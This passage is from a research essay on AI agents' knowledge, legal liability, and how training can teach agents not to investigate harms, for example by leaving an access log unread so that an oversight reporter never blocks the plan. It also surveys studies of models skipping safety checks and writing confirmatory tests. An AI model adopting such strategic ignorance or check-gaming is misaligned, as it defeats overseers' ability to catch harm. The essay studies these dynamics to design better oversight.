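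The choice of doctrine matters in the backup example, where three systems honestly expected no harm but together erased the clinic's scans. If the hospital group had owned all three, and a court treated their information like that of employees, the collective doctrine could attribute knowledge of the danger to the group even though no person or system had worked it out. The identification doctrine would not, because no manager knew. But a separate company owned the backup system, and only that company knew that the system erased its copy. So even if a court added up the knowledge within each company, neither would count as knowing of the danger.

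### A formula for what a company could have known

Perrier tries to make these standards measurable for companies that use AI to search their records. The paper gives each method of finding out a fact a score between 0 and 1:

score = [1 / (1 + T/τ)] × (1 − ε).

T is the expected time the method takes, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the chance of an error. An error can come from retrieving the wrong documents, an AI model misrepresenting them, or a faulty final check. If these errors are independent, 1 − ε is the product of the chances that each step goes right.

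Suppose the reference time is one hour, and reading the access log takes a minute. If retrieval and the final check each fail 1 per cent of the time, and no model rewrites the results, the score is about 0.96. Asking every clinic might be just as accurate but take 120 working hours, which would give a score of about 0.008.

A company has actual knowledge if it has used a method whose score passes a high threshold. It has constructive knowledge if it could have used one that passes a threshold for reasonableness. A company is reckless if it uses a method despite evidence that the method is unreliable, for example if it sends a self-driving car into snow even though the car's vision system did badly in simulated winter weather. Negligence is a general failure to maintain the means of finding out important facts.

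A company is wilfully blind only if it deliberately chose not to use an easy and reliable method, one with a score near 1. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial company about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A search of its records would take seconds, but a manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit, and that instruction is the deliberate act that *Global-Tech* requires.

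Perrier's description of wilful blindness includes awareness of a high probability, but the formula for the score has no term for it. Reading the access log scores 0.96 whether the manager strongly suspects that the clinic uses the archive or has never thought about it. Any company has thousands of quick, accurate searches that it does not run, usually because nobody has a reason to. The size of the possible loss also enters only through the choice of threshold.

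Using the best available method can also attribute too much knowledge to the agent. If a one-minute test would have shown that the scanner needs the folder, the score is high even if nobody would have thought of the test, because the formula measures only the effort of answering a question and leaves out the difficulty of thinking to ask it.

Perrier's simulation compares two invented companies searching 62 documents, some of which use phrases such as "market harmony" for price fixing. A search by meaning can find these documents, which a keyword search can easily miss. Because Perrier designed the cases to give clearly different results, the simulation does not show whether the scores would guide courts well. Courts would also still have to choose the thresholds. Although the proposal concerns companies, an overseer could use the same formula to ask which checks an agent's tools had made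 easy.

### The agent's behaviour as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's behaviour as evidence in a case against people. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's general request shows neither specific knowledge of the copying nor wilful blindness to it.

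Operational Agency is a proposal for examining three features of an AI system after a harm occurs. How the system pursued its goal stands in for intent, what it predicted for foresight, and its safety measures for the standard of care. A graph then traces how developers, companies that adapted or deployed the system, users and other AI systems contributed to the harm, so that a court can divide responsibility among the people involved.

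In the archive case, a court might learn that the agent searched hard for things to delete, that it forecast no harm, and that nothing in its software required it to read the log. The last finding would be the most useful, because it points to a choice somebody made. The agent may have forecast no harm because the danger was hard to foresee, or because nobody gave it the information it needed.

Even good evidence that an agent foresaw a harm would not prove that a person foresaw it. Ashton similarly argues that finding intent in an algorithm may not establish that its owner had that intent, though it could be useful evidence of what the owner knew. If the agent's records show that it predicted harm to the clinic, a court would still have to ask whether anyone read them or should have.

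### Should more capable systems have to know more?

Hand's formula already requires more care from more capable agents, because better tools lower B, the burden of taking a precaution. In the table, asking every clinic cost $1,500, which was more than the $400 of expected harm. An agent that can write to them all and read their replies for $5 therefore has a duty to ask. Perrier argues that legal standards must change in this way, since a board that could have found a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse for not knowing it than one that would have needed months of archive work.

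It matters whose capability sets the standard. If each company has to find out only what its own tools can easily reveal, companies gain by keeping poor tools. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests a better standard, based on the tools that were available at reasonable cost. In a similar example from Perrier, a bank saves money by keeping an old system for detecting money laundering, although its competitors have better ones and it has the data and staff to build one itself. A regulator could argue that the bank should have known what a better system would have found.

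Capability can also be a misleading guide to what a model should have known, because language models store many facts that they fail to recall. A standard based on everything in a model's training data would therefore be too strict. Perrier's error term would help, because unreliable ways of retrieving a fact get a low score.

A higher standard for machines might spread to people. Ashton cites the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's "reasonable robot" argument that if one standard covers human drivers and self-driving cars, then as the cars improve, people will be liable for accidents that no human driver could reasonably avoid. Ashton sees the benefit of fewer road deaths but doubts that it extends to fields such as trading, where the change might only put people out of work. Separate standards avoid this, but they allow people to make errors that would count as negligent in a machine.

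### Liability when nobody should have known

Some harms will happen without anyone breaching the standard of care, however high it is set. If every reasonable check would have missed the scanner, nobody was negligent, and the clinic's patients bear the loss unless someone is strictly liable. Strict liability also gives whoever must pay a reason to look for dangers that no court would have expected them to find. But it makes careful companies pay as well as careless ones, which may discourage some useful work.

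*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability for some crimes. It considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. Such an agent might pay a technician to remove a storage unit, whose criminal liability would probably depend on what he knew about the plan. If he knew nothing and the user had asked only for something lawful, there may be nobody to convict. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. The limit to common knowledge brings back a version of "should have known", so the proposal would not cover a danger as obscure as the scanner's.

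Recent legislation rules out some defences but does not define what an agent should have known. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The hospital group could no longer simply blame its agent, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

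The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defect causes, even if it took every care. But it can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. Showing that it did not know about the defect is not enough. A developer whose agent deletes archives without reading their logs would struggle to use this defence, since a trial run on an archive in daily use would have exposed the problem.

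## Can oversight teach a model not to find out?

The hospital group could try to prevent harm by blocking every plan that its agent reports as harmful. With a perfect reporter, this would stop every plan that the agent knows to be harmful. But suppose the developer keeps training the agent and rewards it for finished tasks. If the agent reads the access log and finds that a clinic uses the archive, its plan is blocked and it loses the reward. It can avoid this loss by never reading the log.

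### What a check costs the agent

Suppose that finishing a storage task earns 10, and that in one task out of five somebody still uses the archive the agent plans to delete. Reading the log costs 1 and always reveals the user. A blocked plan earns 0. The average rewards are

checking: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

not checking: 10.

Reading the log accounts for only 1 of the 3 lost points. The other 2 come from blocked plans, so checking would lower the agent's reward even if there were no penalty for reading the log.

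The reporter is still honest when the manager asks an agent that has not read the log whether the deletion will harm anyone, and the answer is "Probably not." A perfect reporter prevents an agent from earning 9 by reading the log and hiding what it found, but it does not prevent the agent from earning 10 by leaving the log unread.

A later penalty can change this. If harm occurs, suppose people trace it to the agent with probability q and then deduct L. Not checking now earns 10 − 0.2qL on average, which is less than 7 only if qL is greater than 15. If people trace one harm in ten, L has to exceed 150. More generally, for a reward R, a chance of harm p and a checking cost c, the condition is

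qL > R + c/p.

Rare harms therefore need larger penalties. If only one archive in a hundred is in use, qL has to exceed 110.

The manager could also ask for the probability of harm. An agent that has noticed the danger would have to say that the chance is one in five and that it has not checked, and she could withhold approval until it checks. But if she always does this, training will also favour agents that never notice the danger, because they have no doubts to report.

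### Why this needs no intention

Wilful blindness is deliberate, but training can produce the same ignorance without the agent intending it. Reinforcement learning runs the agent many times and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Every run in which the agent doesn't check the log scores 10. A run in which it does check scores 9 if nobody uses the archive and −1 if somebody does. Checking therefore becomes rarer, even if the agent never connects the log with blocked plans. If the manager then asks the agent whether it is avoiding the log, it can honestly say no.

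Once checking is rare, further training may not restore it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models trained on puzzle games in which a player may do better by switching after a failure. When the training games rarely included switching, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

The incentive not to check the log depends on two features of the example. First, the log is useful only for revealing harm. An agent that also needed it to finish the task would keep reading it. Second, a blocked plan ends the task. If the agent could instead delete something else and earn 8, checking would earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 8.6, and a penalty would make checking the better choice once qL exceeded 7.

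### People who prefer not to know

People also avoid information that might oblige them to give something up. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, they knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1, while taking $5 would give that person $5. About three-quarters took the $5. In another version, the $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the other person, and participants could find out which by clicking a button at no cost. About 44 per cent didn't click. When the $6 option was in fact worse for the other person, only 38 per cent of participants took the $5.

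*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in similar experiments. It found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points.

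How often people stay ignorant also depends on the default. In the original setting, participants stayed ignorant if they did nothing. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found less ignorance when participants had to choose it actively. An agent that can delete an archive without opening the log is in the same position as the original participants, because it stays ignorant by default.

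People may use ignorance as an excuse for selfishness. These experiments do not show that a language model has that motive, but training can reward ignorance even in a model without it.

### What language models do when they can look

The most direct test in language models measures the choices they make when prompted, not the effects of training. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) put four models in charge of launching systems such as an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancellation earned nothing. Before deciding, the model could inspect safety evidence. When a safety report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 per cent, GPT-5.5 68 per cent and o3 48 per cent.

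A further test on 50 scenarios separated the cost of looking from the consequences of finding something:

| Model | Inspection is free | Inspection costs 60 points | Inspection is free, but the model must fix any problem, which may delay or cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |

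In the last column, which comes closest to the archive example, only o3 inspected much less. When the prompt kept the duty to fix problems but no longer mentioned delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate rose to 86 per cent. The threat to the launch therefore deterred it more than the duty did. But in the main experiment, all four models were more likely to ask for the report when warned that asking would trigger a review and possible cancellation than when asking would lose them many points.

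Skipping an inspection that uses up 60 points can be sensible. If every problem led to a failed launch, finding one would save 150 points, so inspecting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a problem were above 40 per cent. The models nearly always explained their choices with this kind of reasoning, yet raising the chance from 10 to 70 per cent changed inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. None of their explanations for skipping mentioned a wish not to know, but this is weak evidence about their motives because stated reasons can omit what influenced a choice. Reinforcement learning can also distort stated reasons. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that it can teach models to justify rewarded behaviour and play down its harms.

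### Does training for finished tasks reduce checking?

No experiment seems to have trained a model alongside a reporter that blocks harmful plans and then measured whether the model checks less, though several studies come close. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), leading search agents mostly learn from a reward for the final answer alone. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80 per cent.

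Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more than any permitted strategy. In one task, the model could send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. It finished without breaking the rules in 73 per cent of attempts before training and in 25 per cent after training on task reward alone. But the prompt stated the limit, so this shows disregard for a rule rather than ignorance of a harm. In another example, closer to the archive case, an owner changed a validation rule and replaced an earlier approval, and the model trained on task reward published its work using the old approval.

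Training may also make agents less curious. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw a command described as returning the solution in 98 per cent of runs and used it in 0.5 per cent. An automated judge found no case in which an agent avoided a solution because it suspected a trap. A model fine-tuned only on successful AppWorld runs solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt than one trained on a broader set, but over ten attempts it was less likely to look at the planted solution (27 against 41.5 per cent). The agents gained nothing by ignoring the solutions, so the incentive in the archive example does not explain this apparent habit, which could cause harm.

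Other agents check their work almost every time. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents working at a command line tried to verify a complete solution in 99.5 per cent of cases. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports that further training made an agent re-check almost everything it produced, and reduced how often it wrote its final output straight after an error it had not fixed from 55 per cent of cases to 11 per cent. A reward for finished tasks encourages these checks because they help an agent finish its task, whereas reading a log to protect a clinic does not.

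Experimenters could test the incentive directly by training copies of one model on storage tasks under four conditions. A program would play the perfect reporter by blocking a deletion whenever the agent had read a log that showed a user. The average rewards would be:

| | Plans with known harm are blocked | No plans are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The check costs 1 | Check 7, skip 10 | Check 9, skip 10 |
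| The check is free | Check 8, skip 10 | Check 10, skip 10 |

If blocking teaches the agent not to find out, it should check less often in the bottom-left condition but not in the bottom-right one, where checking doesn't affect the reward. The experimenters could then offer the agent two files that both help with the task and take equal effort to read, only one of which also names the archive's users. If a trained agent preferred the file without the names, it would be avoiding the names rather than the effort. Testing the agent on new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of evidence would show whether the habit spreads.

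### Rewarding the check, whatever it finds

In the archive example, a bonus of more than 3 for reading the log makes checking worthwhile. The bonus should not depend on what the log shows, because the agent would gain by looking where there was nothing to find if only clean logs earned the bonus, and by proposing dangerous plans if only the discovery of harm did.

Rewards of this kind can change behaviour a great deal. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to answer questions, some of them ambiguous. Before training, the model asked for clarification on none of the ambiguous questions. With a reward only for the final answer, it asked on 9 per cent, so this reward did not suppress asking, but it taught the model to ask only rarely. Rewards for asking at the right time and for drawing out useful information raised the figure to 87 per cent. Without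 the reward for useful information, the model still asked on 76 per cent, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

An agent that earns a bonus for every check may learn to make useless ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes "confirmatory self-testing", in which an agent tests only cases that its work already handles. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that coding agents' work passed hidden tests at nearly the same rate whether their own final tests had passed (53 per cent) or failed (48 per cent). One possible remedy is to reward questions that bring out information the model did not already have, as *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) does. Another is to deduct points for answering too soon and for asking about the wrong things, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) does, using a list of what is missing from each question put to the model. Trainers could hide a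 clinic in a practice task and reward the agent for finding it, but they could not do this for a danger they had never thought of.

The size of the reward matters as well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" to medical questions. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.3 took one small model from almost never giving this answer to always giving it. Similarly, an agent with too large a bonus for caution might keep reading logs and never free any storage.

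### Penalizing harm that a check would have found

A penalty for harm gives the agent a reason to choose checks that work, because a useless check leaves the risk unchanged. Trainers should limit the penalty to harms that a reasonable check would have revealed. Penalizing the agent for harms it could not have discovered can teach it only to act less.

The main weakness is q, because during training somebody has to find out that the clinic lost its scans and trace the loss to the deletion, which may take months. An agent can also gain by making harm harder to trace.

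Trainers can avoid the wait by penalizing the skipped check instead of the harm. If they detect every skipped check, a penalty of just over 3 is enough, whereas a penalty for the harm must exceed 15 even if they trace every case. Shen used a similar method, deducting a fixed amount for any recorded violation. In theory this works when the deduction exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. In the experiment it raised the share of attempts that finished within the rules from 25 per cent with task reward alone to 92 per cent. But Shen's program could detect every violation, and trainers can only require checks they know about.

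### Giving the check to a separate system

The developer can also give the investigation to a system whose reward doesn't depend on the storage task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a test of this arrangement on software. Sion and April planted 46 faults in programs, and a verifier that started without the builder's conversation or tests found more of them than the builder's tests did. Using another company's model as the verifier did not improve detection. They warn that a verifier rewarded when the software passes has the same incentive as the builder.

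Sometimes the separate system only has to ask for knowledge the agent already has. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents often recognise a command as dangerous when asked about it but fail to spot the danger while working. The paper proposes a separate verifier that criticises each proposed action.

Clear instructions may achieve some of this without a second system. In Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), *Blind to What They Can Fix*, coding agents improved programs for five kinds of task and also wrote checks to detect later failures. The agents kept a new version only if it did the task better, so they were not rewarded for good checks. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52 and 89 per cent of failures. When Codex was told in its instructions that it would be called back only if a check failed, the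 share of failures its checks missed on new programs fell from 69 to 6 per cent in one game and from 95 per cent to zero in AppWorld. Checks written by three open models still missed at least 84 per cent.

A separate investigator changes the incentive in the archive example. If it reads every log and people block the harmful plans, an agent that does not check earns 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the agent can also replace a harmful plan with a safe one worth 8, checking first earns it 8.6, so training favours checking. This advantage disappears for any harm the investigator misses, and training then rewards plans whose harms neither system detects, even though both would report honestly on everything they know.

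## How can a model be made to investigate before it acts?

An agent that loses nothing by looking still has to decide where to look and when to stop. People can give it a procedure to follow before any action that might do serious harm. For the hospital group's agent, which wants to delete the archive, the procedure could have six steps:

1. List everyone and everything the plan touches. The agent looks up who owns the archive, who has permission to open it, and which programs copy from it or refer to it.
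2. Write down what is unknown, such as whether the clinic still needs the scans and whether anyone could restore them after deletion.
3. Choose a check for each unknown. One question may need the access log, another the current manual, and another a phone call.
4. Rehearse the plan. The agent can delete a copy of the archive in a test system, or make the real archive unavailable for a day, and watch what stops working.
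5. Ask the people whom the plan may affect.
6. Report what it checked, what it found and what it did not check.

Making the list in the first step may lead the agent to recall a fact it has stored or to combine two files it has already read. The checks can find whatever a log or a manual records. Neither helps much with a possibility the agent has not thought of, such as the scanner that will not run unless the archive exists. A rehearsal can reveal that dependence without the agent having to imagine it first. If the agent hides the archive for a day and someone switches the scanner on, the scanner will not run and the clinic will complain.

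A rehearsal has to include whatever is going to break, though. A test system contains a copy of the archive but no scanner, so the deletion goes smoothly there. A simulator built from the agent's own predictor also leaves out the scanner. Hiding the real archive for a day works better, but some patients may lose their appointments that morning, and a day is too short to reveal a program that runs once a year.

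The wording of the agent's questions to people matters. The clinic's staff never open the old scans, so if the agent asks "Do you still use these scans?", they will truthfully say no. "What would stop working if this archive disappeared?" is better because it might prompt a technician to call the scanner's manufacturer.

The final report should describe the reach of each check as well as its result:

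| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens files in the archive? | Read the access log for the past 90 days | Nobody |
| Can anyone restore the files after deletion? | Read the storage company's documentation | No |
| Does anything depend on the archive without opening its files? | None, because the log records only opened files | Unknown |

The agent can write the last row without having thought of a scanner, because it needs to know only what the log records. A technician who reads that row may think of the scanner at once, whereas "I found no sign of harm" would be equally honest but wouldn't bring the scanner to anyone's mind. With a perfect reporter, the manager can also find out whether the agent believes it carried out the checks it lists.

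### What is a check worth?

No agent can check everything. The value of information is the standard measure of whether a check is worth its cost. It is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the agent answers a question first. Suppose a plan gains 10 if it goes well and loses 100 if it does harm, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent. Abandoning the plan gains nothing. The average results are

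acting at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

acting after a perfect check: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

acting after a check that catches 60 per cent of harms: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 7.5.

The perfect check is therefore worth 5 and the imperfect one 3, and the agent should run either only if running it loses less value than that. If the imperfect check also raises false alarms that make the agent abandon a tenth of the harmless plans, it is worth only about 2.

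The value also depends on how likely the agent thinks the harm is:

| Agent's estimate of the chance of harm | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of a check that catches 60% of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Act | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Act | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5% | Act | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | Abandon | 9 | 5 |
| 20% | Abandon | 8 | 0 |

If the chance of harm is below about 9 per cent, the agent would act without a check, so a perfect check is worth the chance of harm times the loss. Hand's formula for negligence compares this same product with the burden of taking precautions. Above 9 per cent, the agent would abandon the plan, so a check is useful only if finding nothing makes the plan worth carrying out. At 20 per cent the imperfect check can't do this, because an agent that acts whenever the check finds nothing gains 8 on average from harmless plans and loses 8 from the harms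 that the check misses.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, derive a similar rule for coding agents. Before an agent changes a program, it can leave each program that relies on it alone, update that program in advance so that it will still work, or pay to test it first. If β is the chance that the change will break a program, the agent should test when

cost of test + β × cost of update < the smaller of (cost of update) and (β × cost of damage).

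The penalty is 0.05 for any update, needed or not, and 0.25 for a broken program. If the penalty for a test is 0.01, testing is worthwhile when β is between 5 and 80 per cent. Below that range the agent should leave the program alone, and above it the agent should update the program without testing.

Real models may not follow such rules closely. In Tafveez's experiment, even a much higher chance of a problem had only a limited effect on how often models inspected the evidence.

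### When the agent sees no danger

If an agent has not conceived of a harm, β is zero. The right-hand side of the rule is then also zero, so the agent concludes, correctly given its beliefs, that no test is worth running, however easy it is. The rule therefore fails for the harms that an honest report is least able to reveal.

People can avoid this by requiring a check whenever the agent is about to do a certain kind of thing, whatever it believes about the danger. Suppose that of 100 plans to delete something, five would do harm. The agent sees a danger in 20 of the plans, and two of the harmful ones are among them. It sees none in the other 80, which include the remaining three. A check costs 1 and catches 60 per cent of harms. With the same gains and losses as before, the average result per plan is:

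| Policy | Average result per plan |
|---|---|
| Never check, always act | 4.5 |
| Check only where the agent sees a danger | 5.5 |
| Always check | 6.5 |

Checking the plans that look safe to the agent prevents an average loss of 180, but the agent estimates that these checks waste 80.

A fixed duty to investigate isn't always worthwhile. In this example, it is worthwhile only if more than about one in 60 of the plans that look safe would do harm. The agent can't estimate that rate, because it believes the rate is zero. People can estimate it by thoroughly investigating a random sample of those plans, or by checking what went wrong after past deletions. They don't have to know in advance what kind of harm they will find. But if the harm is very rare, the sample may have to be very large.

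The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the required check catches harms the agent hasn't thought of as often as those it has. Reading the access log, for example, never reveals the scanner. The agent might discover the scanner if it had to hide every archive for a week before deleting it, but that requirement is more burdensome and delays every deletion.

### Do agents use a simulator when they have one?

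If an agent could try an action in an accurate simulator first, it might find side effects it would not have predicted on its own. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents use a simulator when given one. They used nine models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions of Llama 4 and three of Qwen2.5-VL. In the tasks that required actions, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate.

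Each model worked in three modes: without a simulator, with the option to simulate an action before taking it, and with instructions to simulate first.

When models could choose whether to run a simulation, GPT-5 ran one in only 21 per cent of the action tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in nearly all of them. On questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator, five of the nine models used it less than 1 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 never used it. Qian and colleagues also report that agents misused about 15 per cent of the forecasts.

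Access to the exact simulator lowered the average success rates of six models, left one model's unchanged, and raised GPT-5's by 1 percentage point and GPT-5-mini's by 2. The paper's abstract gives the largest loss as 5 per cent, but its detailed results include a loss of 8 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Requiring models to use the simulator hurt performance more than making it optional.

Inaccurate forecasts can't explain those losses, so the agents must have used accurate ones badly. Some repeatedly planned the same moves without making progress. On the picture questions, agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and a simulation built on a wrong guess could make them more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them. The hospital group's agent could make the same mistake if it simulated the deletion just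 to confirm that it would free enough space.

These results seem to count against a fixed requirement to check before acting, but they come from running a simulation before every move, not only before rare, irreversible ones. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones, and later work has had better results with a different design.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a separate model to warn an agent before it acts. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposes an action. If the separate model predicts that the action will lead to a failure, it describes the failure and the agent chooses again. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead. This raised the success rate from 54.6 to 78.9 per cent in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and from 72.7 to 80.4 per cent on a set of website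 tasks.

The length of the forecast affected the results. In an earlier version that commented on every step, forecasting only the next observation raised the ScienceWorld success rate to 58.5 per cent, while forecasting up to the next subgoal raised it to 66.7 per cent. Forecasting the whole remaining task worked well in ScienceWorld, but on the websites it did slightly worse than no forecast, perhaps because errors build up over a long forecast.

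Wang and colleagues also found that a watcher can learn to warn too rarely. Most steps in the training data were safe, and a watcher trained on all of the data warned the agent on only 3.2 per cent of steps in ScienceWorld. When they removed many of the safe steps before training, the watcher warned on 26.4 per cent of steps and the agent succeeded more often. Serious side effects are probably much rarer than failed steps in a game, so a watcher trained on ordinary records of an agent's work could easily learn not to warn about them.

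The warnings in this experiment were about failures at the agent's own task. The training examples came from comparing successful runs with failed ones, and a run that frees the storage but also stops a scanner counts as a success. Such a watcher would learn nothing about the scanner unless someone recorded the harm and labelled the run as a failure.

### Learning what a change will break

The experiment by Su and colleagues is closer to the archive example because it concerns harm outside the agent's task. A coding agent normally changes one program and runs that program's tests. Those tests may all pass even if the change breaks another program that relies on the first.

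To teach a model about such effects, Su and colleagues repeatedly restored a system of connected programs to a saved state, made a different change each time, and ran the other programs to see which ones broke. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the results. The trained model acted as a coding agent on systems it had not seen. It first listed the programs that a change might affect, then chose which of them to update in advance:

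| | Invented systems, before training | Invented systems, after training | Real software libraries, before training | Real software libraries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of affected programs that the agent listed | 44% | 59% | 28% | 50% |
| Average number left broken | 0.600 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.309 |

The training helped, though the agent still failed to list half the affected programs in the real libraries. The experiment did not compare this training with ordinary further training on code, so some of the gain might have come simply from more practice with code.

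The most relevant cases are hidden dependencies, such as the scanner's need for the archive, which do not appear in the map of connections that software tools can extract. In a companion test, Su and colleagues scored predictions of breaks caused by these dependencies from 0 to 1, with missed breaks and false warnings both lowering the score. On the real libraries, the trained model scored 0.198 and a method that only followed the map scored 0.137. Experience with past breaks improved the predictions, but they remained poor.

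Su and colleagues also used earlier results to decide where to look next, choosing changes to the parts of a system where those results had most often contradicted the map. On the real libraries, this uncovered hidden dependencies about 55 per cent more often than choosing at random. The method does not require guessing what the map is missing. A hospital could similarly record which deletions had unexpected effects and investigate more thoroughly at the sites where they happened.

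When tests took little enough effort, testing every program that might be affected gave better results than using the trained model's estimates to choose which ones to test. This favours always requiring an agent to run a check when doing so takes almost no effort.

### Rejecting plans with a bad forecast

An agent also needs a rule for using its forecasts. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) begins with a coding agent that reorganises a database as its user asked, but silently removes a constraint that other services need. The paper proposes a planner that simulates each possible action several steps ahead, rejects any it predicts will be unsafe, and declines to act if none is left.

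Madapathi tested the planner, without language models, on invented systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another. A planner that knows the system's true rules scores 0, and one that assumes its actions have no effect scores 1. On the smaller systems, a predictor that learned a map of which variables affect which scored 0.25, while the best predictor without a map scored 0.31, a difference within the noise. The map helped more when actions changed two variables at once, which never happened in training. The scores were then 0.18 with the map and 0.28 without it. The larger benefit is probably because a predictor that has learned each influence separately can combine them in new ways.

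Giving the predictor the correct map from the start improved its score only from 0.25 to 0.24, so most of the remaining violations came from errors about how strongly the variables affected one another. An earlier version of the paper reported 36 times fewer safety violations than a rival design. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned no connections and that the test had mainly measured something else.

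In these systems, the predictor always included the variable that mattered for safety. A planner for the hospital group would reject the deletion only if its predictor included the scanner, or a measure that the scanner's failure would change, such as the number of scans per day.

### Making the agent commit to a forecast

Another approach trains the agent to state what it expects and then compares this with what happens. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train coding agents. Before each action, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence, forecasts whether a test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error, and decides whether to trust the forecast.

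During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward α for a trusted forecast that proves correct and loses γ for one that proves wrong. If a forecast is right with probability p, trusting it earns pα − (1 − p)γ on average. This is positive only when

p > γ/(α + γ).

To make the agent trust only forecasts that are more than 80 per cent likely to be right, trainers would therefore set γ at four times α. The agent also receives a small fixed penalty whenever it declines to trust a forecast, so that it does not always decline.

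During this training, the share of the largest model's forecasts about tests that were correct rose from 44 to 69 per cent. This model, which has 32 billion parameters, then solved 57.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 51.0 per cent for a model trained the same way without forecasts. If the agent has low confidence in its forecast or predicts a failure, it can also write three alternative actions and carry out the one with the best forecast. This added 0.6 percentage points for the largest model and 2.4 for a smaller one.

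Ge and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that has to fix one failing test among 242. The obvious fix changes the output of a function that three other parts of the program use. An agent that has to forecast the effect of the change notices those three parts, expects them to break, and chooses a different fix. This is much like checking who reads from the archive before deleting it.

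The method works because a test shows within seconds whether the forecast was correct. If the hospital group's agent forecasts that the deletion will finish without an error, and it does, the agent earns the reward even though the deletion causes a scanner to fail the next morning. To train forecasts about the scanner, somebody would have to trace the failure to the deletion. The agent may still learn a general habit of looking ahead. The trained model did better than its counterpart on eleven sets of questions outside agentic coding, though none of them measured harm.

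### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also tells them to reduce the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within their bounds.

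These instructions partly overlap with the six-step procedure, but they let the model judge when a question is appropriate. The hospital group's agent might ask whether "cut storage costs" allows it to delete medical records, because the instruction is clearly ambiguous. It has no similar reason to ask about a machine if it does not suspect that the machine needs the archive.

Developers also want agents that don't keep interrupting people. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent can do both by investigating without its user's help, such as by reading the log and the documentation. But when only a person has the answer, as with the clinic's technician, the agent has to either interrupt that person or proceed without knowing.

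A more specific rule could settle some of these cases in advance. For example, it could require an agent to check whether a deletion can be undone before making it. Such a rule might have saved PocketOS's database, because an agent knows when it is about to delete something, even if it doesn't suspect a problem.

### When a model knows and acts anyway

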